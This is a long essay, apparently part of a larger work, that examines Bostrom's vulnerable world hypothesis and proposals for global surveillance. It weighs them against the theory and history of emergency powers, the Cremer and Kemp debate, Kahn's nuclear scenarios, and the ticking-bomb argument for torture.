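Walzer was writing about human enemies. In 2008 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin asked whether the doctrine could also cover dangers that involve no enemy, such as a natural pandemic. He imagines poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a new flu virus is emerging among them. It will nearly wipe out another community unless somebody isolates the farmers or forces them to take drugs that are sometimes lethal. The farmers have done nothing wrong and don't know that they are a danger to anyone.

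Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine applies here, because Walzer is concerned with the survival of communities and a virus can destroy one. But Sandin doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Its emphasis on communities seems to allow a small community with no other way to survive to kill a much larger number of people elsewhere, as long as the victims are scattered so widely that no other community dies out.

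The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that every option in a supreme emergency is morally wrong, but that people will fight to survive anyway and need practical rules for doing so. Under his rules, they should treat extreme measures as a last resort, announce them publicly, appeal for international help, act only to survive, and have a reasonable chance of success.

Sandin accepts that these rules could apply to a pandemic but argues that most of them are really moral rules. For example, announcing the plan might be fairer to the farmers, but it might lead them to hide and spread the virus. And people facing near-certain death would have a practical reason to try a drug with a tiny chance of working. He concludes that we should be extremely wary of appeals to supreme emergency, particularly when there is no enemy.

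Walzer places only one limit on leaders in a supreme emergency, which is that they must not cause an even worse disaster. Sandin doubts that leaders could judge this well amid urgency and chaos. The limit is important for global surveillance because the worse disaster could be a permanent tyranny.

### A danger that lasts for centuries

Extinction is horrifying enough to satisfy Walzer's second condition, but existential risks are seldom imminent. Take Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Spread evenly over the years, it comes to

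1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent a year.

A government that used emergency powers only against imminent dangers would hardly ever use them against a risk of 0.18 per cent a year. If it counted that risk as imminent, it could keep its powers for the whole century, and few people now alive would see their ordinary rights restored.

Walzer faced the same difficulty when he wrote about nuclear weapons. Since rival states could destroy each other at any time, he concluded that supreme emergency had become "a permanent condition". He reluctantly defended nuclear deterrence, even though it depends on threatening to kill millions of innocent people. *In Defense of Realism*, by the political scientist David Hendrickson, argues that Walzer begins by rejecting realism, which gives morality little place in relations between states, and ends by accepting it. The criticism has some force, because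 requiring a danger to be imminent does little to limit emergency powers if the danger can stay imminent for decades.

But Walzer's reason for tolerating deterrence doesn't extend to the High-tech Panopticon. He pointed out that people threatened by nuclear weapons can still lead normal lives. If governments had to keep millions of people under restraint to maintain the balance of terror, he wrote, nobody would accept it for long. The Panopticon would place everyone under constant watch, and preemptive incarceration would lock up innocent people.

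The main objection to waiting until a danger is imminent is that it may then be too late to act, as Bostrom fears. Some legal scholars of self-defence think necessity matters more than timing. For example, if a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner on Friday, but Tuesday is the only night he will fall asleep, she may attack him on Tuesday. A government could similarly claim a right to act years before a disaster if it would have no later chance to prevent it.

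The prisoner, however, knows what will happen on Friday, while nobody knows whether a black ball exists. A government could therefore say every year that this was its last chance to prepare for one. The prisoner's argument works much better once scientists have identified a particular danger and can estimate how long a defence would take to build.

### Force against a state that refuses

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom describes a scenario of this kind in which a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble a wide range of objects atom by atom. People could use it to make tiny self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere, which would be much easier than making a reliable defence. Designs for the robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have the machine. Most countries agree to restrict and monitor its use until a defence is ready, but one refuses.

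Where inaction would "with high probability lead to existential catastrophe", Bostrom would have the other countries try persuasion and pressure first. If these fail, he thinks they have a responsibility to use force, even if the country hasn't attacked anyone. They should use no more force than necessary, and perhaps compensate its people, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

Cremer and Kemp cite this passage as an example of the field's willingness to consider extreme responses. They quote Bostrom's claim that the "mere decision to go forward" with the technology counts as aggression, but leave out the words "in the absence of sufficient regulation". They mention that treaties have failed to control the technology, but not his requirements that persuasion be tried first, that catastrophe be highly probable and that force be limited. Bostrom's case, with these conditions, is close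 to Walzer's because the danger is near as well as horrifying and gentler methods have failed.

The conditions are much harder to apply to a real country. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or soon would. The previous September Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, had warned against waiting for proof that might come as "a mushroom cloud". Bostrom likewise argues against waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger, because it "might itself be the end". But Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. In a later preface to his book, Walzer writes that inspections, an embargo and no-fly zones had already contained the regime and made the war unnecessary.

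Bostrom could fairly say that the Iraq war never met his conditions. But he would let a powerful nation or coalition act unilaterally, so the government that wanted to attack would also decide whether the attack met those conditions.

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt built a theory of politics on that problem. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". He argued that no constitution can list every future danger, so somebody must decide when an emergency exists and how to respond. That person holds the highest power in the state, whatever the constitution says about ordinary times. Schmitt favoured a strong president who could make such decisions, and in 1933 he joined the Nazi Party.

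Germany's constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore public order. After a fire at the parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend freedom of speech and assembly, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and protection against arbitrary arrest. The Nazis never restored these rights. In *State of Exception* (2003), the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben treats Nazi Germany as a state of emergency that lasted twelve years, and argues that democracies have also come to use emergency powers as a normal way of governing.

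Agamben's response to Covid-19 shows the danger of treating every emergency as a pretext. In February 2020 he dismissed Italy's first restrictions as irrational and suggested that governments had invented an epidemic to replace terrorism as an excuse for exceptional measures. The virus killed more than 100,000 people in Italy in little over a year. The government ended the state of emergency in March 2022.

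Schmitt's problem would be worse with a black ball than with a virus. Italians could count the dead and argue about the restrictions. But a government might withhold its evidence of a black ball to avoid teaching people how to make one, and citizens would then have to trust the officials asking for more power.

### Securing humanity

A government also has to persuade people that there is an emergency. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to explain how this happens. Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If the audience accepts this, whether or not the danger is real, the issue leaves ordinary politics and people tolerate measures they would otherwise reject.

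Hobson and Corry explain that Wæver was criticising scholars who wanted to treat problems such as poverty and environmental damage as security issues. He thought they had not considered how the language of security, which divides people into "us" and "them", would change the politics of those problems.

In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears used the theory to argue for "existential security", which would make humanity the thing to be protected. He compared policies that protect states with policies that protect individuals, and found that neither provided a framework for dangers to humanity as a whole. He hoped his approach would give existential risks the urgency that governments reserve for threats to national survival, and he accepted that it could legitimize exceptional measures.

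Hobson and Corry answer that somebody would have to decide who belongs to humanity, what threatens it and what may be done to protect it. People have often claimed to act for humanity or civilization while treating others as savages. Humanity also has no government of its own, so existing states and institutions would carry out the policy. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would end up running it and could present the interests of powerful countries as everyone's.

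The eradication of smallpox gives some support to both sides. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization's campaign ended it without giving anyone lasting power over the countries involved. But in the campaign's last years in South Asia, some teams broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. Those teams could go home once the disease was gone, whereas people guarding humanity against every possible invention would never be finished.

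### The Stomp Reflex

Cremer and Kemp write of a "Stomp Reflex", governments' tendency to use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide it from view. They think existential risk would be a perfect excuse, because greater fear makes greater powers easier to justify. They also cite research suggesting that elites do panic in disasters but that mass panic is a myth. A British poll from 1941, cited by Walzer, fits this view of ordinary people. About three-quarters of people in barely bombed rural areas wanted reprisal raids on Germany, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

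One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They say it broadly underpins the surveillance network that Snowden exposed, most notably a programme called PRISM. But PRISM relied on a surveillance law that Congress passed in 2008. A better example is the part of the Patriot Act that the government used to justify collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress set this power to expire at the end of 2005, after about four years, but kept renewing it, and it lasted more than eighteen years before lapsing in March 2020.

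Cremer and Kemp also cite a study by two economists whose main finding is that more people die in natural disasters where constitutions give the executive more advantages in an emergency. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) repeats that finding.

The study covers 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, but only in years when a disaster affected at least one person per thousand. The economists scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what powers it would then gain, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They compared these scores with the number of deaths, allowing for the number of people affected, the country's wealth, its type of government and other differences. The power to suspend rights had the clearest link to higher deaths.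 Governments' respect for people's physical safety also fell further in severe disasters where the constitution let them gain more powers.

Cremer and Kemp write that deaths rise with the number of emergency provisions an executive *uses*, but the economists measured the powers that constitutions *grant*. Whether a government had declared an emergency made no significant difference. If using the powers caused deaths, we might expect a stronger effect where governments had declared an emergency, though governments may act as if there were one without declaring it. The deaths may instead reflect worse rescue services or weaker buildings in countries with such constitutions, which the statistics don't fully account for. The study gives good reason to doubt that sweeping powers save lives, but weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

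Nuclear weapons are Cremer and Kemp's closest parallel to an existential risk. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the Harvard professor Elaine Scarry argues that this arrangement is incompatible with democracy and violates the US constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war.

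The usual defence of giving the president sole control over nuclear weapons is that missiles could arrive before Congress had time to meet. That may justify letting the president respond quickly to an attack, but it doesn't explain why one person should also be able to start a nuclear war. The arrangement began partly as a way to restrain the generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered the military not to use another atomic bomb without his permission. The same control later gave presidents the power that Scarry fears.

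### Emergencies that ended

These examples could mislead if Cremer and Kemp mainly noticed the emergencies that went wrong. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, by contrast, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour.

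Most of the 853 emergencies were therefore lawful, but a lawful emergency can still do harm or last too long. Hindenburg's decree had a basis in the German constitution. Taiwan's government kept the island under martial law for 38 years.

Still, many emergencies do end. Cremer and Kemp cite the fall of the Roman Republic as a warning about emergency powers, but for about three centuries Rome appointed dictators for up to six months at a time, and they generally gave up power on time. The system broke down only after Sulla, who had marched an army on the city, took the office in 82 BC with no time limit.

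During the Second World War, Britain imprisoned almost two thousand people without trial because it suspected them of sympathising with the enemy. It abolished this power in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. Two months later voters removed Churchill from office, which Walzer calls a "classic democratic moment". Other wartime powers lasted longer, including compulsory identity cards, which the government abolished in 1952 after a motorist challenged them in court.

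When Germany surrendered, everyone knew the emergency was over. An emergency based on the possibility of dangerous inventions would have no such clear end, because a government could always say that one might still be discovered. If nothing terrible happened, the government could credit its emergency powers.

Emergencies also end because people outside the government can resist it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Soldiers surrounded the parliament, but enough members got in to vote against the declaration, some by climbing over fences. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. If every legislator had been wearing a device that reported their position and conversations, soldiers could have stopped them on the way.

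### Limits set in advance

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 making emergencies harder to prolong the longer they last. A president could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. After about seven months, 21 members of a 100-seat legislature could therefore block any extension. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the government's actions, and compensate innocent detainees.

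South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. Parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority, but later extensions require 60 per cent. Japan went further in 1947 and left emergency powers out of its constitution because of past abuse, according to WFD, a British organisation that supports democracy abroad. The economists who studied natural disasters recommend restricting the powers themselves, especially the power to suspend rights.

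Ackerman's rule would work for a surveillance system only if ending the emergency also disabled the equipment. The rule would also need a global equivalent, but there is no elected world legislature to hold the vote. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The resolution has no expiry date, and any of the five permanent members could veto an attempt to repeal it.

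Another objection is that a dangerous technology may last longer than seven months. If anyone could make a germ that killed billions, a minority in the legislature could end the emergency while the danger was still as great. Ackerman designed his rule for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government needs time to regain control. Legislators would have to deal with a lasting danger through ordinary laws that courts can review and later parliaments can repeal. Such laws could require DNA screening and licenses for dangerous laboratories without suspending anybody's rights.

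## What do scholars owe when they analyse drastic measures conditionally?

Rules like Ackerman's restrain governments that want drastic powers, but little besides a journal's reviewers restrains scholars who write about such powers. Even if Bostrom's defenders are right that he only works out what a vulnerable world would require, he could still be at fault if he should have foreseen that readers would forget the condition, or if he left out facts that anyone considering such powers would need.

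### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

When Cremer and Kemp published their criticism of existential risk research in December 2021, Cremer announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The announcement drew about 300 comments, a few of them about Bostrom.

An anonymous commenter called Cremer and Kemp's treatment of the vulnerable world hypothesis "very uncharitable". Cremer and Kemp had written that little evidence showed draconian policies to be necessary or effective, as if Bostrom wanted them now. The commenter pointed out that Bostrom was reasoning from a hypothesis he doesn't claim is true, and that he discusses the dangers of surveillance "at length". A second commenter agreed that Bostrom gives only a pro tanto reason, but added that many supporters of the hypothesis seem to think it is probably true.

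Cremer replied that it doesn't matter whether Bostrom is speculating about global surveillance or wants it. When a text could justify extreme actions, she wrote, what matters is "how readers perceive his work and who the readers are". She noted that he had published the idea in a policy journal, repeated it in popular interviews and released it as a book in German. The anonymous commenter answered that leaving out Bostrom's hedges was still misleading, and that Cremer and Kemp could have reported them and then argued that he underestimates the risks of his remedies.

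The commenter was asking what Bostrom claimed, while Cremer was asking what his claims might lead people to do. She is right that a careful text can have bad effects, but a critic still has to describe it accurately. If Cremer worries about readers who never see the caveats, she has a particular reason to include them, because many people will know Bostrom's paper only through hers. She also asked people to judge her own paper by its arguments and not its "perceived tone", and Bostrom could ask the same for his.

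Another commenter, who had studied analytic philosophy, took Cremer's side and accused the effective altruism community of a "motte-and-bailey". This is the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's term for advancing a claim that is hard to defend, then retreating to a safer one when challenged. The commenter said that effective altruists use philosophical writings to influence governments and donors, then insist that the writings are merely hypothetical when people object.

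The commenter's other example was a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because workers in rich countries produce and invent more. The qualification narrows the claim, but a donor could still act on it.

The commenter proposed that authors either present such a text as philosophy or write it as policy advice and take full responsibility for the risks. For Bostrom, the first option would have meant publishing in a philosophy journal and replacing the "Policy Implications" box with a note. The second would have required him to study the history of totalitarian surveillance, explain how his system could itself become an existential risk, and warn readers much more bluntly against misusing it. The commenter thought six sentences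 on the possible harms were far too few.

The anonymous commenter had quoted those six sentences to show that Bostrom discusses the dangers at length. He also warns about turnkey totalitarianism elsewhere in the paper, but "at length" still overstates how much he says about the dangers.

The motte-and-bailey charge fits the way Bostrom presented the paper better than it fits his advice to governments. His practical advice was to screen DNA orders and check laboratory staff, so he wasn't lobbying for the Panopticon and then retreating to philosophy when challenged. The second standard, a serious account of the harms, is also more useful than the first, a note saying that the article is philosophy, because journalists rarely repeat such a note but could report the harms.

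### When the reader already accepts the condition

A similar argument arose in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok's forum essay attacking Bostrom's remedy. Tabarrok thought it "overall unclear" whether Bostrom was recommending surveillance or analysing it, and cited the "Policy Implications" box. A defender replied that Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. Tabarrok answered that the essay assumes such black balls exist, and that on this assumption Bostrom "explicitly advocates" surveillance.

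That goes too far, since Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would outweigh the harms. Still, Tabarrok's answer shows why some readers may give little weight to the word "if". Someone who already believes that a black ball is coming will read a conditional argument as an argument about the real world. So it matters that many of the hypothesis's supporters think it is likely to be true.

### Why examine terrible options at all?

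The best reason to analyse drastic measures in calm times is that frightened governments adopt them whether or not anyone has studied them. Ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Roosevelt signed the order that led to the imprisonment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. A public study before the war might have made the injustice and uselessness of mass internment harder to ignore.

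But Roosevelt did have some analysis, because an investigator, Curtis Munson, had reported to him before the attack on Pearl Harbor that Japanese Americans were overwhelmingly loyal. Analysis helps in a panic only if people with power will listen to it. Scholars who want to prevent abuses therefore have a reason to reach judges, journalists and opposition politicians as well as the officials who would run the system.

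Stopping people from discussing dangerous ideas has drawbacks too, as Cremer and Kemp discovered. They wrote 28 versions of their paper and consulted more than 20 reviewers. Cremer wrote that some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend the field's funders. She didn't know whether the fear was justified, and several funders replied that they welcomed criticism.

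In the same discussion, a commenter called Rubi argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the spread of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them. Rubi later explained that this meant declining to pay for such arguments, not censoring them. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, objected that funders shouldn't make research money depend on agreement with their views. Somebody else pointed out that nearly everyone would suppress some information, such as instructions for making untraceable poisons.

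Policy arguments differ from instructions for making poisons because critics can answer the arguments in public. A rule that let funders suppress dangerous arguments would also favour whatever the funders already believed. Cremer and Kemp would probably have had more trouble publishing under it than Bostrom.

### How hypothetical cases can do harm

People may think an event more likely simply because they have imagined it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. Vivid stories about black balls could have a similar effect. But Carroll measured expectations, and a reader who finds a surveillance state easier to imagine may also find it more frightening.

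There is better evidence that caveats disappear as research reaches the public. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities with the journal articles and the resulting news stories. Forty per cent of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the articles did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58 per cent of the news stories did too, against 17 per cent when it didn't.

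Much of the exaggeration therefore began with the universities and not the newspapers. Authors can't control every headline, but they usually have some say over abstracts, summaries and talks, which are what most people will see. Bostrom is more responsible for what he left out at TED than for how a technology website presented his draft.

Hypothetical cases can also mislead careful readers, because the person who invents a case decides which facts to include. An author who assumes that a system reliably catches plotters has settled one of the hardest questions about it by assumption. Tabarrok objects that surveillance is necessary or sufficient against a homemade plague only if Bostrom defines the problem to make it so.

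### Herman Kahn and the unthinkable

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, met the same criticism sixty years earlier. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he argued that some nuclear wars could be far worse than others, so governments should prepare to survive one. In a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", he estimated that the economy would take one year to recover if two million Americans died, ten years if 20 million died and a hundred years if 160 million died. Kahn thought most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

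James Newman, a mathematician who had helped draft America's first atomic energy law, reviewed Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for Scientific American in March 1961. He called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed. Newman thought calm calculations about millions of deaths made nuclear war seem like something governments could manage.

Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply. Its editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined, saying it would be more profitable to think about the thinkable. Kahn instead made his case in a book, *Thinking about the Unthinkable* (1962). He compared his critics to Victorians whose refusal to talk about forced prostitution had helped it continue. When people complained of his icy rationality, he asked whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

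Later history supports both men. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, studied how someone might set off a nuclear bomb by accident or without permission. His work helped persuade the government to fit bombs with coded locks, which nobody could have designed while refusing to think about the danger.

But Kahn's table left out nuclear winter, which may be the worst effect of a nuclear war. In the 1980s scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across the world. A 2022 study estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Kahn couldn't have known this in 1960, but his precise figures made the consequences look better understood than they were.

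Kahn also found that people can take an example as a suggestion. He described a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked, partly to show that a more frightening deterrent isn't always a better one. He reported that nearly everyone rejected the machine, except some scientists and engineers who cared too much about making deterrence effective.

Bostrom's Panopticon resembles the Doomsday Machine in that both authors describe an extreme device in vivid detail to make a theoretical point. Both also use dark humour, which is easy to mistake for indifference, and both think that preparing for a catastrophe is safer than improvising.

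The main difference is that when Kahn wrote, nuclear weapons already existed and generals had plans for using them, which would have stayed in place if he had kept silent. No government has a High-tech Panopticon or knows of a black ball, so describing either does more to introduce an option than to expose an existing danger. Kahn also openly recommended policies, including fallout shelters, and briefed military audiences on them. Newman was therefore attacking a programme as well as a set of scenarios, and Bostrom's critics can't claim to be doing that to the same extent.

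### The ticking bomb

In the standard hypothetical case for torture, a bomb is hidden in a city. The police have caught the man who planted it, but he refuses to say where it is, and torture is the only way to find it in time. Most people who imagine this case feel some pull towards torturing him.

In his 1978 article *Torture*, the philosopher Henry Shue conceded that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like this, but denied that we can infer much from it about real cases. He wrote that "artificial cases make bad ethics". He also thought torture should remain illegal, so that an official who believed an exception was justified would have to defend it in court.

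Shue developed the objection in *Torture in Dreamland* (2006). He argued that the story misleads people by assuming convenient facts that are rarely true, such as that the police have the right man and that he will quickly tell the truth. He argued that it also misleads them by leaving out inconvenient facts, above all that effective torture would require an organisation of trained torturers, which would look for more work.

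Some arithmetic shows how much the added facts matter. Suppose an interrogator is 80 per cent sure of each of five things: the bomb exists, the prisoner knows where it is, he will tell the truth under torture, he will do so in time, and no gentler method would work. If these are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent.

The torture would be pointless or unnecessary two times out of three, even though the interrogator had good reason to believe each part of the story.

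The legal philosopher David Luban argued in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005) that the ticking-bomb story is designed to extract a concession. Once opponents of torture admit that they would allow it in one imaginary case, they can no longer claim to oppose it on principle, and can only argue about when it should be allowed. Luban thinks the important decision is whether a state should make torture a practice. A state that did so would have to decide where to train torturers and who would supervise them.

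Governments have used this kind of reasoning. In an August 2002 memo, the US Justice Department advised the White House that interrogators accused of torture might be able to plead necessity. It argued that any harm to a prisoner would "pale to insignificance" beside an attack that could kill hundreds or thousands. The Central Intelligence Agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons. A Senate committee later found that at least 26 of them didn't meet the government's own standard for detention. The committee also examined 20 cases in which the agency credited its harsh methods with a counterterrorism success, and found the claims wrong in fundamental respects.

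Shue's objection applies to parts of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom includes "extremely effective" policing among his remedies, which assumes the police and their machines would work. He also says much less about how officials might expand the system than about the disasters it might stop. Preemptive incarceration is the closest parallel, since it would harm a particular person based on a guess about what he will do.

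In other ways Bostrom is more careful than people who use the ticking-bomb story. He describes an institution with offices, staff and costs, which makes clear that he is discussing a permanent system and not a single desperate act. He also accounts for uncertainty, since the case for surveillance weakens as the hypothesis becomes less likely. Luban's point about concessions also applies less to surveillance than to torture. Many countries ban torture absolutely, so one exception changes the nature of the rule, whereas every government already allows some surveillance and the argument is about how much.

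### Is Bostrom's paper an information hazard?

In his influential paper *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He uses the term again in the easy-nukes story, saying the American government couldn't explain its ban on nuclear physics in any detail without creating "an unacceptable information hazard".

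The 2011 paper distinguishes many kinds of hazard, including the "data hazard", which comes from specific details such as the genome of a deadly virus. The 2019 paper contains few such details, since it doesn't explain how to make a black ball or build surveillance software. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details. But the idea of watching everyone was not new in 2019. George Orwell had published *Nineteen Eighty-Four* seventy years earlier, and the Chinese government was already running an extensive surveillance system in Xinjiang.

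Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which somebody makes a known idea more dangerous by drawing attention to it. This category fits his paper best. A dictator already knows that cameras are useful, but might learn from Bostrom a respectable reason for installing them, which is that humanity can't survive without them. A government could also use his cost estimate and his argument for building the system before anyone can see the danger.

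A fair assessment also has to include the benefits of publishing. The paper warns people about turnkey totalitarianism and has prompted others to look for better remedies, including Ćirković's map of technologies. Bostrom was somewhat like Szilard in the paper's story, since he couldn't warn people about a dangerous apparatus without describing it. His critics have the same problem, because each time they quote the freedom tag to condemn it, more people hear about it.

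These considerations favour publishing the argument, but they don't settle how to publish it. Bostrom could have explained the four kinds of vulnerability and the need for reliable policing without designing the tag, naming the monitoring stations or calculating a price. The design has some value as a warning because it shows readers how intrusive such a system would be. The price is less useful as a warning, and Bostrom uses it mainly to suggest that the system could become affordable.

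### Has any government used the argument?

Nobody in the forum exchange named an official who had used Bostrom's paper to justify surveillance. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state might co-opt the argument, but their warning doesn't report an actual case. No public example has emerged in the wider dispute either. Such evidence could look like the American memo on torture, in which a government states the argument in its own words.

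Governments have also justified surveillance without this argument. China's government had already defended its system in Xinjiang as a protection against terrorism and separatism before the paper appeared.

The lack of examples counts against the claim that the paper has already caused this kind of harm, although officials seldom cite philosophers and some of their reasoning is secret. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the argument would be most useful to a government after a disaster that resembled a black ball, such as an attack with a homemade germ, and that hasn't happened yet. Cremer's warning is therefore a good reason for care, but she would need stronger evidence to show that Bostrom should have kept silent.

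### What to look for in such a text

Several checks can help readers judge a conditional argument for a drastic measure. Bostrom's 2019 paper does well on some and badly on others.

1. **Compare the analysis of harms with the analysis of benefits.** Bostrom's account of the harms is too brief to pass.
2. **Look for the ways the measure could fail.** He mentions several, though many are in the endnotes.
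3. **Read only the summary and the last paragraph.** Neither the "Policy Implications" box nor the final sentence says that Bostrom has reached no overall judgment.
4. **See whether the author offers milder measures.** Bostrom does, and he recommends starting with them.
5. **Ask how anyone would know that the condition was true.** Citizens might have no way to check for a black ball that officials were keeping secret.
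6. **Imagine the argument in the hands of the government you trust least.** Bostrom limits the policing to acts that almost everyone opposes, but he would leave the government to decide which acts those are.
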